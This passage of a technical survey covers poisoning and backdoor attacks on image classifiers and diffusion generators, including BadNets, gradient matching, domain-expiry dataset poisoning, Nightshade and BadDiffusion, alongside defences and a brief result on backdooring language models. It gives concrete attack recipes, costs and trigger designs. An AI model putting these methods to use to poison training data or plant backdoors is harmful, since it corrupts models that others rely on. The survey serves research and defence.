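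Developers can reuse a protective encoder in other generators, but the protection, like perturbations, transfers best between closely related models. Zhang and colleagues put the encoder they had trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 into three other generators. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, attack success fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. In DreamShaper and Protogen, which differ more from version 1.4, it fell only to 61.27% and 42.96%.

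Training takes 1,000 rounds of about 79 seconds each on one Nvidia A6000 processor, or nearly 22 hours. Replacing the 30-step search in each round with a single step cuts this to under three and a half hours but raises attack success for nudity to 28.87%. This loss of robustness is modest compared with the complete failures that one-step training can cause in classifiers.

More recent work applies the same idea to memorised pictures, which a generator reproduces almost exactly from its training data. *Finding DoRI* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model reproduce such pictures, and a form of adversarial fine-tuning that stops it. The fine-tuned model also withstood the attack used in the main AdvUnlearn tests. The paper argues that a model which resists the strongest attack will also resist weaker ones, though it acknowledges that other methods might still work. With classifiers, however,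 different attacks often succeed on different images. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to diffusion models, describes countermeasures in general as still at an early stage.

### What a certificate would have to state

A certificate for a classifier states that the label stays the same within a given radius. The same statement about a generator would nearly always be false, because almost any change to the input changes some pixels of the output. A certificate would have to limit the size of the change instead. With the random noise z held fixed, it could state that

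$$\|G(x+\delta,z)-G(x,z)\|\le B\qquad\text{for every }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

where G is the whole generator. A network with a limited slope would satisfy this, but the many denoising steps make B large. If each of 50 steps can stretch a difference by 10%, the whole process can stretch it more than a hundredfold. A limit on pixels also says little about content. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values without anyone noticing, while closing a person's eyes changes only a few.

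The other option is to limit how much the distribution of outputs changes. Total variation, for example, is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of pictures can differ between two distributions. The mathematics behind randomised smoothing gives such a limit for SDEdit, which adds Gaussian noise to a photograph before denoising it. Two Gaussian clouds whose centres lie a distance d apart, each with standard deviation s, have a total variation of 2Φ(d/2s) − 1. No later processing can increase it. In a pixel-space model that starts from step t, the total variation between edits of the clean and the perturbed photograph is therefore at most

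$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\|\delta\|_2}{2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\right)-1$$

For a 32 by 32 pixel image, a budget of 8/255 and a start at step 500, the limit is 0.39. If 5% of the edits of the clean image have some fault, at most 44% of the edits of the perturbed image can have it, whatever the attack. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is sixteen times as large, so the limit is practically 1 and guarantees nothing. In a latent model, the change in the latent replaces δ, and the encoder can make that change larger. The argument doesn't cover editors that use the image as a reference without adding noise to it.

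Such a guarantee would work against an artist, since it limits the damage a protective perturbation can do. The artist would instead need a proof that the perturbation changes every edit by at least some amount, for every generator and cleaning method that someone might use.

Prompts are discrete, so a program could in principle check every small change. A 50-character prompt with a 100-symbol alphabet allows about 10,000 single-character changes and tens of millions of two-character changes, and each would need its own calculation.

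### Denoised smoothing beyond classification

Smoothing relies on a vote, but a program can't take a vote among pictures that all differ, and averaging them gives a blur. It can still use the denoising step to clean the input. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tests this by putting a diffusion model in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, for four tasks: classification, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object), depth estimation (judging how far away each point is) and retrieval (finding photographs of the same building). None of these tasks generates a new picture, but segmentation and depth estimation produce a value for every pixel, which makes them closer to generation than classification, which produces a single label.

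The program adds noise once and denoises in one step, without estimating a certified radius. The low setting uses step 10 of the noise schedule and the high setting uses step 396, roughly σ = 1 on the scale used for certificates. The table gives results for the smallest DINOv2 on clean pictures and, in the last column, on pictures attacked with PGD at a budget of 3/255.

| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise | Attacked, no denoising |
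|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 94.89% | 95.54% | 80.60% | 0.0% |
| Segmentation, overlap with correct regions | 79.26% | 79.03% | 61.30% | 10.5% |
| Retrieval, mean average precision | 84.46% | 83.82% | 62.03% | 0.46% |
| Depth, error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 6.41 |

Denoising at low noise levels has almost no downside but protects poorly. When attacks were computed without the denoiser, classification accuracy was 46.3% under PGD and 2.2% under SIA, which also applies random transformations to the image. Including low-noise denoising in the attack computation weakened the defence further.

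High noise stopped every attack Belousov and colleagues tried but harmed all four tasks. On the largest version of DINOv2, the depth error rose by 57%, from 0.42 to 0.66. They report losses of 14% to 33% on the other tasks, though the largest in their table is 27%. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat, so the segmentation was empty. An image editor that cleaned its input this way could lose objects the user wanted to keep.

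The protection at high noise may also be weaker than it looks, because the attacks used one random noise sample per step, whereas the stronger tests of DiffPure averaged over as many as 20. Smoothing theory does not guarantee protection at this budget either. Changing every value in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by 3/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6, which exceeds the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 1.

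## Poisoning and backdoors in classifiers

A poisoning attack can begin long before anyone uses the classifier. If the company training the model collects images from websites it doesn't control, the attacker doesn't need access to the company.

### Three aims and one objective

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on all kinds of images. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) cites a study in which an attacker who controlled 3% of the training data cut test accuracy by 11% despite strong defences. The model's owner will probably notice such a loss during testing.

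Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the label for one chosen image and leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. In an example from *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), a classifier gets nearly all pictures of dogs and parrots right but labels one particular picture of a dog "parrot". The attacker never alters that picture. A backdoor works on any image that contains the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the image in advance but must be able to add the trigger to it later.

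All three aims fit one optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; A\big(\theta(\Delta)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Δᵢ is the change to training image i, which is zero for every image the attacker can't modify. The right-hand side is ordinary training on the poisoned data, which produces the weights θ. A measures how far those weights are from achieving the attacker's goal. In targeted poisoning, A is the loss on the chosen image with the attacker's label. For a backdoor, A is the average loss on images with the trigger, again with the attacker's label. For indiscriminate poisoning, A is minus the loss on ordinary test images.

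An attacker can calculate exactly how to poison a very simple classifier. Suppose the classifier looks at one pixel, which averages 0.7 in nine training pictures of cats and 0.3 in nine of dogs, and puts the boundary halfway between the averages, at 0.5. The attacker wants it to label a cat picture with the value 0.52 as "dog". Adding one training picture labelled "dog" with the value 0.9 raises the dogs' average to 0.36 and the boundary to 0.53, so the cat picture falls on the dog side. Any value above 0.7 would also have worked.

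No such formula exists for a deep network. Training on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes in batches of 128 images takes about 39,000 weight updates, and computing the exact gradient for one poisoned pixel would require backpropagating through all of them. The result would hold only for one set of starting weights and one order of images, neither of which the attacker knows.

Attackers therefore approximate the effect of training on the poisoned data. *MetaPoison* (2020) follows this effect through only a few training steps and averages it over many partly trained networks. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Witches' Brew* that MetaPoison with 24 networks takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. Most other attacks avoid having to model training on the poisoned data.

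### BadNets

An attacker who can change labels can create a backdoor without any optimisation. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a dishonest company that trains a network for a customer. The company copies some training images, adds a small trigger to the copies, gives them the label it wants and trains as usual.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a few bright pixels in a corner as the trigger. In one version, they trained the network to classify every marked digit as the next one up, and it did so for more than 99% of marked test images. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network trained only on clean images, so testing on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor. The attack worked even when only 10% of the training images were marked.

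BadNets trained a detector to read stop signs as speed limit signs whenever a sticker was present. The attack worked on 90.3% of signs with a yellow square, 94.2% with a picture of a bomb and 93.7% with a flower. The detector also misread a real stop sign near the researchers' office that had a yellow Post-it note on it. With the bomb backdoor, average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a customer who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious.

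A backdoor also partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network got 74.9% of clean signs right and 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

That network's backdoor gave signs with the yellow square a randomly chosen wrong label. Gu and colleagues traced it to a few groups of neurons that were active only when the square was present. When they made the inputs to those neurons twenty times stronger before the retraining, accuracy on marked Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

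### Poisons with correct labels

Anyone who looks through the BadNets training data can see stop signs labelled as speed limits. Clean-label attacks avoid this by changing only the images, so slightly that a person would still give them the same label. Shafahi and colleagues' method, feature collision, starts from a base image b, such as a dog, and a target image t, such as a particular fish that the classifier should call a dog. It looks for the poison

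$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

where Φ computes the network's features just before its final layer. The second term keeps the poison looking like the dog, while the first moves its features close to those of the fish. (PhotoGuard's encoder attack pulls a picture towards a target in the same way.) Training then shifts the boundary to put the poison on the "dog" side, and the fish ends up there with it.

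This works very well if the victim retrains only the final layer. One poisoned image among 1,801 training images was enough for each of the 1,099 targets, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average. The test was easy for the attacker because the final layer had more weights than there were training images, so it could fit them all, including the poison.

If the victim retrains all the layers, the network learns to distinguish the poison's features from the target's, and the attack fails. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using 50 poisons, each blended with a faint copy of the target at 30% opacity. About 60% of these attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10. A 30% blend can change a pixel by far more than the usual limit of 8/255, but it is often hard to see in images this small.

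Geiping and colleagues found a better way to poison networks trained from scratch. If an attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the weights in the desired direction. Gradient matching makes correctly labelled images produce a similar push:

1. The attacker takes an ordinary trained network and computes the gradient of its weights for the target image with the wrong label.
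2. The program perturbs the poison images, within the budget, to make their combined gradient point in the same direction. It minimises one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.
3. It repeats this from eight random starting points and keeps the set of poisons with the best match.

If the gradients stay aligned during the victim's training and the steps are small enough, each step that fits the poisons also moves the model's prediction for the target towards the wrong label. The attacker optimises the alignment for only one set of weights, so it isn't guaranteed to last through training, but in practice it often holds well enough for the attack to work.

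| Attack | What the victim trains | Poisoned images | Largest change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Final layer, dogs and fish | 1 (0.06%) | 2/255 | 100% |
| Feature collision with blending | All layers, CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | 30% blend | About 60% |
| Gradient matching | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 16/255 | 90% |
| Gradient matching | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 8/255 | 45% |
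| Gradient matching | From scratch, ImageNet | About 640 (0.05%) | 8/255 | 80% |

Under the conditions in the third row, feature collision without blending succeeded 1.25% of the time and *MetaPoison* 42.5%. Gradient matching also needs much less computation than *MetaPoison*. Geiping and colleagues used it to poison ImageNet in under four hours on one graphics processor, and estimate that *MetaPoison* would have taken more than 500 days.

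The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim randomly shifted and flipped the training images, as most people do. It recovered to 91.25% when the attacker applied the same random changes while computing the poison, much as expectation over transformation does for printed objects. Poisons also work less well on architectures the attacker didn't use to compute them. With perturbations limited to 8/255, poisons computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded only 8% of the time against VGG11, but using several architectures as surrogates raised this to 35%.

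### Making data useless for training

The owner of a picture can also be the one who poisons it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed perturbations that stop a network from learning anything useful from a person's photographs. Their objective is adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

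The perturbation makes each image so easy to classify that its loss is close to zero. A network learns from its errors, so it learns little from such an image. If all the images in a class share one perturbation, the network can also learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the objects.

Protecting every CIFAR-10 training image with a perturbation of at most 8/255 cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from about 95% to 20%. But when 20% of the training images were left clean, accuracy was 87%, hardly better than the 84% from training on those clean images alone. The protected images therefore contributed little, but they didn't stop the network from learning from the others.

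Protecting only their own photographs may be enough to stop a network from learning to recognise an individual. Huang and colleagues protected the photographs of 50 of the more than 10,000 people in a training set. The trained network recognised those 50 people in 16% of clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. It could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's photographs.

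Adversarial training undoes much of the protection. Huang and colleagues themselves reported that it restored accuracy to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that the perturbation lowers the ordinary loss, but an adversarial change to the protected image can raise it again, which gives the network something to learn. The paper proposes perturbations that minimise the loss after such a change. Simple image processing undoes the protection just as effectively, as CIFAR-10 results from *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) show. Each figure is accuracy on clean test images, so a low figure means the protection worked.

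| Training images | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG, quality 10 | JPEG, quality 50 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.59% | 92.80% | 85.22% | 90.89% | 84.19% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 10.10% | 69.29% | 84.80% | 87.82% | 84.28% |
| Robust version | 29.00% | 69.83% | 84.15% | 77.65% | 85.93% |
| Targeted adversarial noise | 25.90% | 26.36% | 84.77% | 90.31% | 83.57% |

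After adversarial training or strong compression, the network did about as well on protected images as on unprotected ones. Even the robust version of the protection failed against the adversarial training used in this test.

Newer methods account for compression in their design. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) simulates JPEG while computing the perturbation, which lowered accuracy after compression from 63% to 39%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) makes its perturbations using only linear classifiers, on the theory that the protection works by giving a network an easy linear pattern to learn. It reports strong resistance to JPEG. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads the perturbation over coarse and fine detail and reports accuracy near chance at many compression levels, but it lowered accuracy by only 4 to 6 points on a pretrained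 CLIP image encoder. All these results come from the developers' own tests. The owner also has the same disadvantage as an artist who uses Glaze.

### Poisoning a dataset through the web

All these attacks assume that poisoned images reach the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined how an outsider could get them there. Datasets such as LAION-400M, which covers about 400 million pictures, are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

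At 2023 prices, domains hosting 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost no more than $60 a year. Some of COYO-700M's domains had already expired while its makers were still collecting the dataset, so on the day it came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

The buyer of a domain can't change the captions in the dataset, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the pictures alone was enough. They selected 1,000 pictures with suitable captions from domains costing $1,000 in total, replaced them in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of cases. In a second test, 1,000 poisoned pictures made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack on the public datasets they checked.

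Attackers can also poison datasets built from Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but many datasets use official snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the change even if an editor removes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though blocks on suspicious accounts would lower the figure. Most of the affected datasets contain text, but some image datasets also draw on Wikipedia.

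Dataset makers can protect against expired domains by supplying a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code computed from the original file, so that downloaders can reject any picture that has changed. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues' warning, and the most widely used download tool gained an option to check them. But harmless changes also alter the hash. Of 2.9 million pictures from an older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard more than half. Hashes also can't detect pictures that were poisoned before the dataset's makers collected them.

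For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth.

### Number or share

Larger datasets are safer if an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of examples. Carlini and colleagues say that earlier attacks on image-text models often needed about 0.01% of the data, which is 300 poisons in a dataset of 3 million pictures. The same share of LAION-400M would be 40,000, but 1,000 were enough for a 60% success rate. Gradient matching shows a similar pattern, with roughly 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 and 640 for ImageNet, although ImageNet is about 25 times as large.

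*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports that poisoning a small number of examples also works when the attacker changes captions instead of pictures. On CC3M, a dataset of about 3 million captioned pictures, 50 to 75 poisoned captions put the attacker's chosen result in the top five or ten search results more than 80% of the time.

These comparisons suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set, but they mix different attacks, models and budgets. A proper test would use the same attack on datasets of several sizes. Alexandra Souly and colleagues did this for language models in 2025 and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every model and training set size they tested. Their result may not hold for images.

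The share of poisoned data clearly matters in indiscriminate poisoning. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a network was still accurate when 80% of the data was protected, because it could learn enough from the clean remainder. A backdoor or an attack that causes a single wrong answer doesn't compete with clean data in the same way, since few clean images contain the trigger or closely resemble the target.

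### Looking for traces of a poison

Some defences use a network's features to find poisoned images. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry train a network on the suspect data and examine the features of all images that share a label. They subtract the average, find the direction in which the features vary most, remove the images that lie farthest from the average along it, and train a new network on the rest. If 95 clean images have the value 0 in that direction and five poisoned ones have the value 10, the average is 0.5, and the squared distance from it is 0.25 for each clean image and 90.25 for each poisoned one.

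Xiangyu Qi and colleagues weakened this defence in 2022 by adding the trigger to some extra images and leaving their labels correct. The network then can't rely on the trigger alone, and the features of the poisoned images move closer to those of clean ones.

*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares each training image with its nearest neighbours in feature space. This suits feature-collision attacks, which might place a picture of a frog among aeroplanes in that space. Gradient matching doesn't need a collision, and Geiping and colleagues found that filters of this kind did little better than guessing against it. Differentially private training, which limits each image's influence and adds noise to the gradients, did help, but bringing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

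Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, examines the trained network instead of the data. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to every image. If nine labels each need a patch of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

An attacker can avoid this test with a trigger that isn't small. WaNet, from 2021, bends the whole image slightly, so no small patch reproduces its effect. The test is also poorly suited to the BadNets attack that makes the classifier label each digit as the next one, because that trigger doesn't give all images the same label.

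Trigger reconstruction is still in use. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies it to CLIP models adapted by prompt tuning, which learns a few values to use in place of words in the captions. Triggers reconstructed using 1,000 unrelated images produced the backdoor's label 95% of the time on average across ten datasets. With 100 images, the average was 60%, and the rate on one dataset was only 1%.

Fine-pruning builds on the discovery that BadNets had neurons reserved for the trigger. Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) removed the neurons that were least active on clean images and then trained the network a little further on clean data. They also designed an attack against the pruning step, in which the attacker prunes the network first, plants the backdoor in the remaining neurons, and then restores the pruned ones. A defender who prunes the network removes only the restored neurons. The further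 training is meant to counter this attack, since it also changes the neurons that clean images use.

Fine-pruning works better against some triggers than others. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) tested it with 5% of the training data available as clean images. Fine-pruning cut the success rate of BadNets to 2.1% and of WaNet to 5.4%. But Blend, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image, still succeeded 41.4% of the time, and CTRL, a clean-label backdoor, succeeded 98.5% of the time. Neither was designed specifically to defeat fine-pruning, so an attack that was might succeed more often.

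### A guarantee from many models

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi (2020) certify predictions against poisoning by taking a vote over models, rather than over noisy images as smoothing does. The defender splits the training data into, say, 250 parts by hashing each image, then trains a separate model on each part. Each image an attacker inserts goes into only one part, so it can affect only one model.

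Suppose 150 models label a test image "cat", 60 label it "dog" and the other 40 choose other labels. The lead is 90 votes. In the worst case, each inserted image turns one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead by two. After 44 insertions the vote is 106 to 104, and "cat" still wins. A 45th could produce a tie at 105. The answer is therefore certain to stay the same for up to

$$\left\lfloor\frac{150-60-1}{2}\right\rfloor=44$$

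inserted images, whatever they look like and whatever labels they have. No other label can catch up sooner, since even one with all 40 remaining votes would need 55 changes to draw level.

Changing an existing image counts as removing one and inserting another. If the changed image's new hash puts it in a different part, the change can affect two models, so the same lead protects against only 22 changed images. The proof also requires that each model depend only on its own part of the data. If all 250 models start from the same pretrained network, an attacker who has poisoned that network could change every vote.

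Splitting the training data lowers accuracy because each model sees so little of it. With 250 parts, a CIFAR-10 model trains on only 200 images. Using more parts limits the damage from each poison but makes the models weaker and their votes less decisive. Levine and Feizi guaranteed the answers for at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine inserted images, far fewer than the 500 poisons used in gradient matching.

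## Poisoning and backdoors in diffusion generators

Attackers can poison diffusion generators in much the same ways as they poison classifiers. An artist can poison a generator by publishing altered pictures and waiting for a company to collect them for training. Someone who trains or fine-tunes a model can also plant a backdoor in it and then offer the model for download.

### Nightshade

The team behind Glaze later built Nightshade (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a tool to discourage companies from training on art without permission. Unlike Glaze, Nightshade attacks the base model, so that everyone who uses that model gets wrong pictures for some common word. A poisoned model might draw a cat whenever the prompt mentions a dog.

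The crude way to do this is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. A thousand such pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time on all four models tested. But a program that compares pictures with their captions found 89% of the false pairs, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. Nightshade keeps the captions honest and changes the pictures:

1. The program collects captioned photographs of dogs, finds the 5,000 whose captions lie closest to the word "dog" in a text encoder, and draws its samples from these at random.
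2. A generator makes typical pictures of cats from a prompt such as "a photo of a cat".
3. For each dog photograph, the program computes a perturbation with Glaze's objective, using a cat picture in place of the repainted artwork and an LPIPS limit of 0.07 instead of 0.05.

A poisoned image can look like a dog to a person and have a caption about a dog, but a generator trained on such images learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

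Glaze's perturbations needed about 800 samples to have the same effect. Shan and colleagues attribute Nightshade's strength to the consistency of its samples. Ordinary dog photographs vary in pose, background and caption, so their gradients partly cancel in training, whereas Nightshade's samples all push the model towards a typical cat.

Nightshade tested poisoning attacks on 121 concepts, comprising 91 objects and 30 art styles. The experiments used one latent diffusion model trained from scratch on a million captioned pictures, and three pretrained models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd IF), each updated with 100,000 new picture-caption pairs. An attack counted as successful when a CLIP classifier didn't recognise the requested concept in the generated picture. Without poison, the classifier missed the concept less than 8% of the time. Attacks succeeded 70% to 80%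 of the time with 50 poisoned samples, and more than 84% of the time with 200.

The damage from poisoning one concept spreads to related words, so replacing "dog" with "puppy" in a prompt doesn't avoid it. The table gives attack success rates on Stable Diffusion XL by how far a concept is from the poisoned one in the text encoder's embedding space.

| Distance from poisoned concept | Concepts | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
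|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The results in the last row are no worse than a clean model's, but some effects reach further than these distances suggest. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled sample images for prompts that named the fantasy painter Michael Whelan.

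### How many samples a real generator would need

Shan and colleagues say a few poisoned images are enough because of what they call concept sparsity. LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set, has about 600 million captioned pictures, but more than 92% of the nouns in its captions each appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures. A poison aimed at one word has to counteract only the pictures for that word and related words, not the whole dataset.

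In a test on the model trained from scratch, the number of poison samples needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, averaging about 2% of that number. The average concept in the training set had 2,260 related pictures, so 2% is about 45 samples.

If an attack must poison a fixed share of the data, it needs more samples in a larger dataset. About 0.104% of LAION-Aesthetic, or 624,000 pictures, relates to "dragon", so a 2% share is about 12,500 samples. The 100-sample result for Stable Diffusion XL comes from a small update to a finished model. At the same frequency, an update of 100,000 pairs contains only about 104 pictures related to dragons, so 100 poisoned samples nearly match the number of clean ones. Companies do update models in this way, but poisoning a larger update would probably take more samples.

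The most dramatic result came from poisoning 250 concepts with 100 samples each. This raised the FID of Stable Diffusion XL from 15.0 to 39.6, close to the 49.4 of pure noise, and degraded images for prompts the attack had not targeted. The result needs the same caution because the 25,000 poisoned images made up a fifth of the data used to update the model, alongside 100,000 clean ones.

Nightshade also transfers between models. With 200 samples, perturbations computed on one model succeeded 72% to 90% of the time on the others. Those computed on latent models succeeded 79% to 90% of the time on DeepFloyd IF, a pixel-space model. This is surprising, because DeepFloyd IF has no encoder to mislead, and Xue and Chen's perturbations hardly affected its edits. Training on a perturbed picture is different from editing one, but that alone doesn't explain why the model learns "cat" from what look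 like pictures of dogs.

General-purpose filters did little to stop Nightshade. Comparing pictures with their captions caught 47% of its samples, again with a 10% false alarm rate. That leaves 159 of 300 samples, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one lowered it by less than 6 points, because the captioning program also labelled the pictures as dogs. LightShed, a later detector trained on Nightshade's output, recognised nearly all such pictures, so a company that looks for this particular tool can do much better.

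Shan and colleagues ran all their tests on models they had trained or updated themselves, so their results don't show whether Nightshade has affected any generator in public use. They report 250,000 downloads of the program in its first five days, but downloads don't measure how many poisoned pictures a company collected or kept after filtering. In the experiments, all the samples for one word also pointed to the same wrong concept. Artists working separately may choose different words, or link the same word to different wrong concepts, which would weaken the attack by making the samples less consistent. Shan and colleagues suggest that image owners could coordinate their choices.

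### Triggers in the starting noise

Most published backdoors for generators assume an attacker who controls both the training process and the data. This assumption is plausible because, as Truong and colleagues note, anyone can upload a manipulated model to an open platform.

A generator without prompts has only its starting noise as input, so the first attacks put the trigger there. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced BadDiffusion, which gives the model a second forward process. The ordinary one leads from a training picture to noise centred on zero. The second leads from the attacker's target picture y to noise centred on a picture r that contains the trigger:

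$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;y+\big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n$$

Under the schedule described at the start of this report, the weights on y and r are about 0.28 and 0.72 at step 500. By step 1,000, y has all but vanished and x′ is r plus standard noise. The denoiser then has to learn the way back:

$$L_{\text{poison}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|n+c_t\,r-\hat n_\theta(x'_t,t)\big\|^2,\qquad c_t=\frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}$$

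At step 500, c_t is about 0.48, so the correct answer is the noise plus roughly half of r. When the ordinary sampler subtracts a small portion of this estimate, it removes a little of the trigger along with the noise and moves towards y. The attacker only has to add the trigger to the starting noise and can leave the sampler unchanged.

Training mixes this loss with the usual one. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GoodDiffusion*, write the mixture as

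$$L=(1-\pi)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\pi\,L_{\text{poison}}$$

where π is the poison rate, the share of training given to the backdoor. The two terms hardly conflict, because ordinary noise almost never resembles triggered noise. Suppose the trigger is a square of 14 by 14 pixels that shifts each of its 588 colour values by 0.5. Each shift is only half the noise's standard deviation, but together they move the centre of the noise by 0.5 × √588, or about 12 standard deviations.

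Chou and colleagues took a model already trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for 50 passes through the data. The table shows an easier and a harder combination of trigger and target. FID measures the quality of pictures generated without the trigger. SSIM measures how closely pictures generated with the trigger match the target, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Poison rate | FID, stop sign to hat | SSIM | FID, grey box to corner pattern | SSIM |
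|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.83 | 0.00 | 14.83 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 8.32 | 0.65 | 9.92 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 7.57 | 0.98 | 10.98 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 8.17 | 1.00 | 12.86 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 7.77 | 1.00 | 20.10 | 1.00 |

The paper concludes that a poison rate of 5% is enough in most settings, but its results better support 10%. Across all ten combinations of trigger and target, SSIM was between 0.27 and 0.65 at 5% and at least 0.92 at 10%. The lower FIDs may come from the fine-tuning itself, so they don't show that a backdoor improves a model. The paper's comparison with fine-tuning on clean data doesn't settle this, because it reports an FID of 28.59 and describes that as better than 14.83, although a higher FID is worse.

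On larger face photographs, with a pair of glasses as the trigger and a cat picture as the target, a poison rate of 20% cut the mean squared error from 0.385 to 0.003. FID without the trigger fell slightly, from 8.43 to 7.43.

TrojDiff, from Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, shifts the noise and also shrinks it. With g for the trigger, its forward process is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\big(\gamma\,n+(1-\gamma)\,g\big)$$

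With γ = 0.6, for example, TrojDiff starts sampling from a mix of six parts noise to four parts trigger. The target can be a single picture or a whole class. Up to 96.9% of attacks on a face model succeeded when the target class was in its clean training data, and more than 98% succeeded when it was not. But TrojDiff's sampler must also subtract the trigger at each step, whereas BadDiffusion trains the denoiser to do this. To use TrojDiff against a service, an attacker would therefore have to replace its sampler, and anyone who can do that has little need for a backdoor.

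BadDiffusion is similarly limited because it depends on the sampler the victim uses. When a backdoored model was meant to draw a stop sign, its mean squared error from the target image was 0.009 with the ordinary sampler. With a faster sampler that skips steps, the error rose to 0.128, close to the 0.148 of a model with no backdoor. VillanDiffusion removes this limit. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of these attacks, describes VillanDiffusion as a general framework that covers many samplers and models with or without prompts.

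A trigger in the noise is also hard to deliver, because most programs generate the starting noise themselves. The threat is more realistic when people supply a picture, as they do for inpainting. Chou and colleagues found that a backdoored model repaired ordinary damaged pictures but produced the target when the picture contained the trigger.

### Triggers in the prompt

RickRolling, by Lukas Struppek and colleagues, retrains only the text encoder, so that any prompt containing the trigger, which anyone can type, gets an embedding the attacker chose. The denoiser is unchanged and correctly generates what the embedding describes. As with AdvUnlearn, a user can undo the change by restoring the original text encoder.

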